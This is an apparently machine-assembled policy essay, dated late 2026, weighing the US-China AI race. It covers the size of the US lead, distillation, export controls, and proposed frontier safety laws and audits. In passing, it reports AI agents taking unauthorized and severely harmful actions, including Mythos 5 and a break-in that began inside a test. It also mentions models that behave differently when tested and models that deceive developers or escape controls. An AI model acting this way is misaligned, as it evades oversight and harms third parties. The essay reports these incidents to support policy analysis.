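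Other causes have little to do with speed. A slow developer can also set an impossible task by mistake, reward cheating without noticing, or use software with an undiscovered flaw. Anthropic publicly supports pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress, but its models still broke into real systems. So did a model that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no models to sell and no commercial rivals, was testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the model, Mythos 5, internet access, and that it took a series of unauthorized actions.

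Haste therefore explains the late response better than it explains the agents' behavior. Slower developers would probably have met many of the same failures, but with more time to notice them and correct the next model. That time is useful only if developers learn from it. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks better training environments may explain the improvement. Continued development can thus make models safer, although a 30% rate is still alarming.

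### Would a careful leader be safer?

The best safety argument for racing is that a less careful rival could otherwise take the lead and lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, citing a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many groups can build a dangerous system, the least cautious group may decide what happens to everyone.

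Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example in which it looks rational. In the example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as that loss of control. Racing therefore looks like the smaller risk to the United States.

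The example leaves out war. If racing also brought a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 15% plus 10% of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5% would also make holding back safer, even with no risk of war.

Katzke and Futerman believe that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. How much trust this takes depends on how attractive winning is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race between them is worth 1, and being left behind is worth 0. If racing alone is worth only 2, because of the dangers, a country should hold back whenever it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone is worth 9, that chance must be more than 50%. If it is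 worth 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough. Much of the disagreement between supporters of speed and restraint is about how much racing alone is worth.

A careful leader also has to stay careful, which would be hardest during rapid self-improvement, when a lead matters most. Katzke and Futerman warn that methods for controlling one model may then fail on a far stronger one, with very little time to develop new methods. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety. The argument for a careful leader is sound, but it doesn't justify removing safety rules to get the lead, because it applies only to a country that has strong rules and uses its lead to follow them.

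### If loss of control is very unlikely

Some experts think that developers will keep control of even very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none. If the risk is tiny, the fifth premise becomes much easier to defend, because speed adds little existential risk. The safety argument for an American lead also becomes weaker, because even a careless rival would be unlikely to lose control of its AI.

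A risk of human extinction would have to be very small to count as "tiny." Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction would be about 33 times that limit.

War would remain a danger even with perfectly obedient AI, because a rival that expected to be disarmed would still have reason to attack. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a chance of war above 20% would make racing the worse choice. Restraint might even become harder, because victory is more tempting when the winner need not fear its own AI. Obedient AI could also threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would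 make a coup far more likely to succeed.

If Fearon is also right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a rival would have much less reason to attack, and coming second would be bearable. The race would then be mainly about wealth and influence, which are weak grounds for setting safety rules aside. Fearon worries more that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological and chemical weapons. A lead over China does not prevent that, because these groups could use an American model.

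## How far a slower leader would fall behind

Supporters of speed say that the United States' lead is too small to give up any of it for safety. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The third premise of the race argument, that regulation slows developers by enough to matter, depends on how long the lead is and how much of it a given rule would use up.

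### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one score for each model. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts how long ago an American model first reached that level. For example, no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024, by which time the gap had reached 14 months. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four.

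Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so the true American lead is probably longer than the gap between release dates. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds two months for this, based on the writer's personal estimate, which brings the lead to about nine months.

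Other evidence suggests that the American lead has almost disappeared. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April 2026. The figure comes from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a ByteDance model scored 1,464. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero, but a 39-point gap means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This is a small difference in everyday answers, and it cannot be converted into a lead in months.

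In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Within a day it took first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that even before Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

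Trends like this depend on the choice of test. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one popular index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on December 3. When Dborin repeated the exercise with 18 tests, the average gap was flat at just under five months. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

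Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defense researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese developers tune their models to the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

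The gap looks larger in hacking, where a lead in models matters most to a military. In a joint British and American government test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models three to ten months behind American ones, and seven months is a reasonable middle value. All of them measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. If China's conditions change, that is a poor guide to how long it will need to match today's American models.

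### How a follower keeps up

American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, so their seven-month lead is surprisingly short. Much of the reason is fast following, in which a trailing developer makes progress by using a leader's models, methods, data or leaked secrets.

The best-documented channel is distillation, in which a trailing developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so a company can guard those perfectly and still lose much of their value.

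Distillation is cheap because it skips the most expensive part of the leader's work. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend over half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. A follower can train on the leader's solutions without running the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

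Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, mostly about software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk.

The other channels are harder to measure. A follower learns from papers, blog posts and gossip which methods work, so it avoids paying for experiments that fail. It can buy specialized training data months after the leader did, when the price has fallen. Spies can steal research secrets or a model's weights.

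An American slowdown would affect these channels differently. Distillation requires access to a model, so it slows when companies release fewer models or release them later. Cheap second-hand data also depend on someone having paid full price earlier. Spies, however, can steal a model before it is released. But overall, a follower has less to copy when the leader moves more slowly. Followers are often compared to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it.

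Some people in China share this view. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly concludes that a company with less compute than its rivals can overtake them only by improving its own algorithms and data faster than they do.

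Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from a new design, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that the campaigns Anthropic first reported had a "very mixed" effect. Saif Khan, a technology policy researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

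### Converting compute into months

The ChinaTalk analysis builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months, based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute. It then estimated that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation. The second figure relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments.

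These numbers give a rough exchange rate. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings, so each doubling of the compute advantage is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. In general:

**Lead from compute, in months = 3.25 × log₂(US compute / Chinese compute)**

If a rule reduced American companies' compute by 2%, their compute advantage would fall from 16 to 15.68 times, and their lead would shrink by 0.09 months, or about three days. If they gave up half their compute, the advantage would fall to 8 times and the lead would shrink by 3.25 months. At the same rate, the 6.5 months China gains from distillation equal what it would gain from having four times as many chips.

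The loss from giving up half the compute also depends on how fast following responds:

| Case | Lead from compute | Recovered by fast following | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half the compute, fast following unchanged | 9.75 months | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
| Half the compute, fast following still recovers half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 4.9 months |
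| Half the compute, fast following cut in half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 6.5 months |

In the last case, the United States gives up half its compute but keeps its whole lead, because better defenses against copying offset the loss.

The calculation assumes that every doubling is worth the same and that both countries use compute about equally well. The second assumption is reasonable. Chinese companies have found important ways to save compute, but American companies can copy them and have more chips for experiments.

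It also assumes a single cut, after which compute grows equally fast in both countries. A rule that froze American compute would reduce the American lead much more. If China's compute doubled every year while America's stayed constant, the United States would lose 3.25 months of its lead each year.

The conversion rate between compute and lead time is uncertain. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) equates a 10-fold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the top of that range, a 2% cost still means a delay of only about six days, but giving up half the compute would erase the whole average lead that Epoch AI estimates. The case for light rules is therefore much more secure than the case for deep cuts in compute.

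### Paperwork, delays and limits

Safety rules can raise a developer's costs, delay its releases or limit its research, and each affects the lead differently.

Alexander estimates the first kind of cost by looking at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report to the government any that could. He puts the cost of such tests at about $25 million, which is 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allows another 1% for a later round of rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

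So a country that could train a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. These estimates are informal, and Alexander considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that many such rules may follow. If compute doubles every 3.25 months, one rule that took up 10% of compute would set American companies back about 15 days. Ten such rules would leave them with 35% of their compute and set them back almost five months. A few light rules would hardly affect the lead, but a government that kept adding heavier ones could lose most of it.

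Alexander worries more about rules for organizations that use AI than about rules for developers. Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, would have required yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions. He believes China expects to stay behind in models but hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If so, rules that discourage ordinary organizations from using AI could do more damage than rules for a few rich developers.

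Delaying releases sets the leader back less than it seems to, because it also delays copying. Suppose the public lead is seven months, the true lead is nine, and American companies hold every new model back for six more months while continuing their research. If Chinese progress did not depend on American releases, the public lead would fall to one month, but the true lead would still be nine. If Chinese models slipped by the full six months, the public lead would stay at seven and the true lead would grow to fifteen. The result would probably fall somewhere in between.

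A delay thus mainly hurts customers and the companies' sales. A government that had early access to unreleased models, as Trump's June order allows, would not have to wait. The 30-day review in that order would also do far less harm than a six-month delay. Even if it had no effect on Chinese progress, it would shorten the public lead by only about one month.

Limits on research slow the growth of AI capabilities. The 3.25-month rule gives a rough estimate of how far a country would fall behind if it limited compute, but not if it limited AI-run research, because the rule is based on years in which people did most of the work. If AI agents could double the speed of progress, a country that banned them would fall much further behind than if it had only given up a few chips.

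A slower leader would keep its lead for a while. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its models become able to double the pace of AI research, and it bans using them for this. Both countries continue at the old speed for seven months, until China's models reach the same level. If China then lets its models run research, it gains one month on the United States every month and catches up seven months later, about 14 months after the ban began. China would probably take longer, because AI models doing research also need compute for their experiments, but a permanent ban would be hard to keep up unless China adopted one too.

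### How the lead could still be lost

The best argument for speed is that a leader that slows down just as models learn to improve themselves could lose far more ground than past trends suggest. Building AI is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that Chinese companies appear to be closest to American ones in software, partly because they have copied American work so heavily.

The lead may also be shorter than seven months. If Raschka's 93 days is right and fast following did not slow, giving up half the compute would erase the lead. Chinese companies would still have all the answers they had already collected from American models, and could keep learning from released models for some time.

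Sacks adds that burdens accumulate. After Kimi K3 came out, he complained that the United States was blocking data centers, piling up state rules and considering approval requirements for new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to News Anyway. Blocking data centers could matter a lot, since fewer of them means less compute. But as with slow permits for power projects, Congress could fix that without loosening safety rules.

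Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that China's other supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data would not matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of limited use to AI developers without advanced chips.

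Amodei wants companies to slow down, but he writes that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This limit may be too strict, since it assumes that those projects would keep their present speed even with less to copy from the leaders. But it is a sensible warning against relying on a precise forecast of how much they would slow.

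### Protecting the lead instead

A government that wants a longer lead can also slow its rival down. The main methods are export controls on chips, better security against theft and limits on distillation.

Export controls have kept China from making advanced chips in large numbers. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States now produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China narrows the gap partly by buying American chips legally, smuggling them and renting time on machines abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there.

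A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some existing operators must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue.

Nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the United States cut off both completely, China would lose about 45% of its compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, this would add about 2.8 months to the American lead, nearly enough to offset giving up half of America's own compute.

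Enforcement will be incomplete, but early signs suggest it works. When Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Zhipu has missed the expected November release of its next model, GLM-5.5, and one source blamed the new rule for a possible delay into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These are mostly anonymous accounts from the first weeks of the rule, and Chinese companies have an interest in blaming Washington for their delays. But Tencent's president has also told analysts that training will slow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months.

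Selling advanced chips to China would shorten the US lead. In a 2025 projection that Alexander cites, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips there freely. If such ratios lasted, falling from 10 times to twice would shorten the lead by about 7.5 months, roughly 80 times the reduction from a 2% compliance cost.

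Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have nevertheless supported looser chip controls while warning that China is close behind. They argue that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. But anyone who thinks every month counts should object to chip sales much more strongly than to safety tests.

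Security against theft matters most for unreleased models. A spy who stole the best model's weights would wipe out the whole lead in that model, including any months gained by holding it back. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased weights, and Alexander points out that the same protections stop hostile AI from escaping and foreign spies from breaking in. A safety rule like this could lengthen the lead, but nobody has published a measurement of how much theft such rules prevent.

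Anthropic and OpenAI now limit distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says its measures have reduced the data that distillers harvest by 90–99% and might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These results measure how much data distillers get, and getting 90% less data does not necessarily mean learning 90% less. If distillation lost half its value, the United States would gain about three months.

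Copiers are already adapting. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, customers can still see the steps a model takes even when its reasoning is hidden. Some of the Chinese research on avoiding detection comes from people affiliated with the military, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

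Congress could strengthen these measures. In December, several bills to restrict China's access to chips were moving through Congress, according to Mint. In April, lawmakers had advanced the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, on smuggling, and a separate bill against distillation, according to an article from Fudan University. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal and punish it as severely as breaches of chip controls. Such a law would benefit Anthropic commercially by making its models harder to imitate.

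### Objections to controls

Export controls can work without stopping every buyer. Evasion takes money and time, and large training runs need many good chips in one place, which are harder to hide than a few boxes. Critics say that determined buyers will always find a way around the controls. Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards in 2026 because these fall just below the legal limits, and middlemen may next lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan. But the agency that enforces the rules had only about $50 million a year for its work on chips when Alexander wrote, so enforcement had plenty of room to improve.

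A more serious worry is that controls will push China to make its own chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have good reason to try harder to become self-reliant. Progress has been slow. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. Analysts quoted by Lin think Huawei's chips could partly fill the gap by 2027.

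Selling chips to China would probably not stop its push for self-reliance. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect the domestic chip industry. Export controls may still make China try harder, so they are better at delaying China by a few years than at securing a permanent lead. They could also make China less willing to negotiate over AI.

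Controls can also damage trust in American technology. When the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 in June, customers abroad learned that Washington could take away a product they relied on. The next day, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 at less than a tenth of the price, with open weights that American officials could not withdraw. By August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

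This is a strong objection to sudden bans on foreign customers, but a weaker one to controls aimed at Chinese developers. If Moonshot cannot rent servers in Malaysia, the owner of those servers loses a customer, but a German company loses nothing. Heavy use of free or cheap models also brings in little money. Companies with closed models took 96% of the revenue from AI models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Chinese companies would also need many more chips to serve the customers that American companies lost.

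Rostoum argues in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* that the United States cannot win only by restricting China and must also invest more in talent, compute and infrastructure. The United States can do both, because Amazon expects to be short of compute this year and next, and American companies will buy the chips that Nvidia does not sell to China. More data centers would also give the United States more compute to spare if it later decided to slow down.

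The hardest problem is deciding when the lead is large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States must be before it can comfortably slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Most of the policies she examined implied that a larger lead is always better. Without a number, officials can treat every gain from export controls as a reason to protect the lead a little longer, and the time the lead was supposed to provide for safety never gets used.

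## Safety standards for AI developers

A longer lead makes AI safer only if developers use the extra months for safety work, and a company that does so alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Senator Adam Schiff calls this a "collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He argues that voluntary self-regulation is hard to sustain because companies that put safety first risk falling behind. A safety standard addresses this by holding every developer it covers to the same requirements.

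### How a common standard changes the race

Some invented numbers show how this works. Two companies each expect to earn 100 from a new model. Testing it thoroughly costs a company 10, including the cost of the delay. If only one company skips the tests, it releases its model first and takes 15 in sales from the other. Each company that skips them also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs both companies an average of 12 in lawsuits and lost trust. The first company then earns:

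| First company's choice | If the second company tests | If the second company skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 90 | 63 |
| Skip | 103 | 76 |

The first company earns 13 more by skipping the tests, whatever the second company does. The second company is in the same position, so both skip the tests and earn 76 each, though each would earn 90 if both tested.

Suppose a regulator fines any company that skips the tests. A fine above 13 makes testing the better choice, even for a company that cares only about profit. If inspectors catch half of the companies that skip, the fine must be above 26. A standard therefore needs inspectors who can find violations and penalties that outweigh the gain from skipping the tests.

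A Chinese competitor not bound by the standard would avoid the cost of testing, but a few light rules would hardly affect the American lead. The three companies in Gan's model raced into danger even without a foreign rival, so a standard for American developers could reduce the danger even if China never adopted one.

### Who must comply

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets stricter requirements for larger AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers in the July version. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases the model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and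 pass a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire outside experts to assess its safety continuously.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, proposed in June 2026, would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

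These thresholds partly address the objection that large companies will use regulation to shut out small ones. A start-up below them is exempt from the most expensive requirements, which still apply to its biggest competitors. But high thresholds could also let a company use distillation to make a dangerous model with less compute than the law covers. The July bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds without a new law but, it seems, not lower them. Raising them would keep burdens down as training gets cheaper, but it would not help if smaller models became dangerous.

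The definitions in a safety law can also leave gaps. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably not have covered the break-in that prompted it, because that incident started inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

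### What developers must test for

The July FRONTIER bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a cyber, biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers would write their own thresholds and methods for assessing these risks, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

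Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could use this standard to revive the race argument, claiming that staying ahead of China is a benefit large enough to justify almost any risk.

Under the proposed SAFE AI Act, by contrast, the government would set the safety standards, and developers would have to meet them both before using a model internally and before releasing it. A model can do damage before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

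All these proposals depend on tests that may not work well. A developer can train its model to do well on known tests without making it safer. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected an official inspection. Testers can keep their tests secret and watch models in ordinary use, but they cannot test everything. Passing is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than failing is of danger. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece that supports the FRONTIER Act, concedes that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe.

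Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly. If Congress wrote specific tests into law, developers might still be running them years after they stopped being useful. The FRONTIER Act leaves the technical requirements to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write the first set and could revise them later without a vote in Congress. A future administration could use the same power to weaken them.

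### Who checks

The FRONTIER Act relies on "independent verification organizations", private assessors licensed by the government. A very large developer would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The *Washington Examiner* piece argues that licensing would attract money and talent to the science of testing, work that a few small nonprofits now do with whatever access they can negotiate.

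Other groups want the government to do the checking, at least at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that a private market for this work does not yet exist and will take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could also be faster and more independent. The institute warns that a required government test is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

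Private assessors have another weakness if the developer chooses and pays them, because a strict assessor may lose the contract to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, based on its framework, that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not affect the evaluators' independence. That condition is hard to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report on assessors' independence every year, which might expose the problem but would not remove its cause. The government could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the assessors itself.

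### What developers report and what happens on failure

Incident reports let regulators learn from failures before a worse one happens. The July FRONTIER bill would require developers to report stolen or improperly accessed model weights, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with an earlier draft of the bill, explains that the state laws are narrower in one respect because their definitions of a critical incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. Under those definitions, a company might not have to report agents that escaped but were caught before they caused harm, even though regulators could learn a lot from the case.

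The FRONTIER Act would require an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full finding. The suspension could cover development and internal use as well as release, and the developer could challenge it in court.

The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, and $10 million for defying an emergency order. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, which is about 11% of annual AI development spending even for a company that barely qualifies as very large. Such a company might pay that to win a race, but it would find the $900 million fine for defying a 90-day order harder to accept, especially since a willful violation would also be a crime.

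Anthropic's draft uses almost the same definition of catastrophe but makes it harder for the government to act. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today, and that the company put its business interests first. Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies".

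There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since the Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 led Anthropic to cut off every customer over a problem the company considered narrow. But a judge could review an emergency order after the department issues it, as the FRONTIER Act allows, which would protect companies without leaving the model running in the meantime. Hashim's criticism also shows that regulatory capture can produce weak rules as well as heavy ones that only large companies can afford.

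### Promises, state laws and federal bills

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
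2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other layers.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories include all five main American frontier developers, but a company that reached the frontier later would not have made the same commitments.

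The accord's main weakness is that each company largely decides what counts as success. It names no common auditor or shared method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies that take very different precautions could all claim to comply. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. In the numerical example, a moral promise works only if a company that breaks it loses more than 13 in reputation or government goodwill.

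The accord could still do some good. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by December 31. Companies that sell to the government have reason to comply, and according to the accord, its steps might later become law. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, warning that more powerful models are becoming harder to oversee.

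State laws make some safety standards legally binding. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must make their safety plans public and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect in New York a year later, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. Since the law counts only companies with yearly revenue above $500 million as large, each fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's yearly revenue. That may be enough to make a company publish a document, but it gives the company little reason to delay a valuable model.

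Companies cannot easily avoid a state's law by moving their offices, because few want to give up customers in California or New York. A single state can therefore influence developers across the country. The tech industry prefers a single national law that replaces state laws. Its trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. But that estimate depends on the group's assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what safety rules for a handful of frontier developers would cost.

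The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called that draft the best federal safety framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which spares stronger state laws, would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

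Two stronger bills have joined it. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a licensing system that requires approval before any advanced model is released to the public. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Department block unacceptably dangerous releases and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it could limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

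| Standard | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | The company and an outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| State laws | California's in force, others to follow | Mostly the company, with outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Registered outside evaluators | Commerce may ask a judge to halt a model |
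| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, under revision | Licensed private assessors | Daily fines and emergency suspensions |
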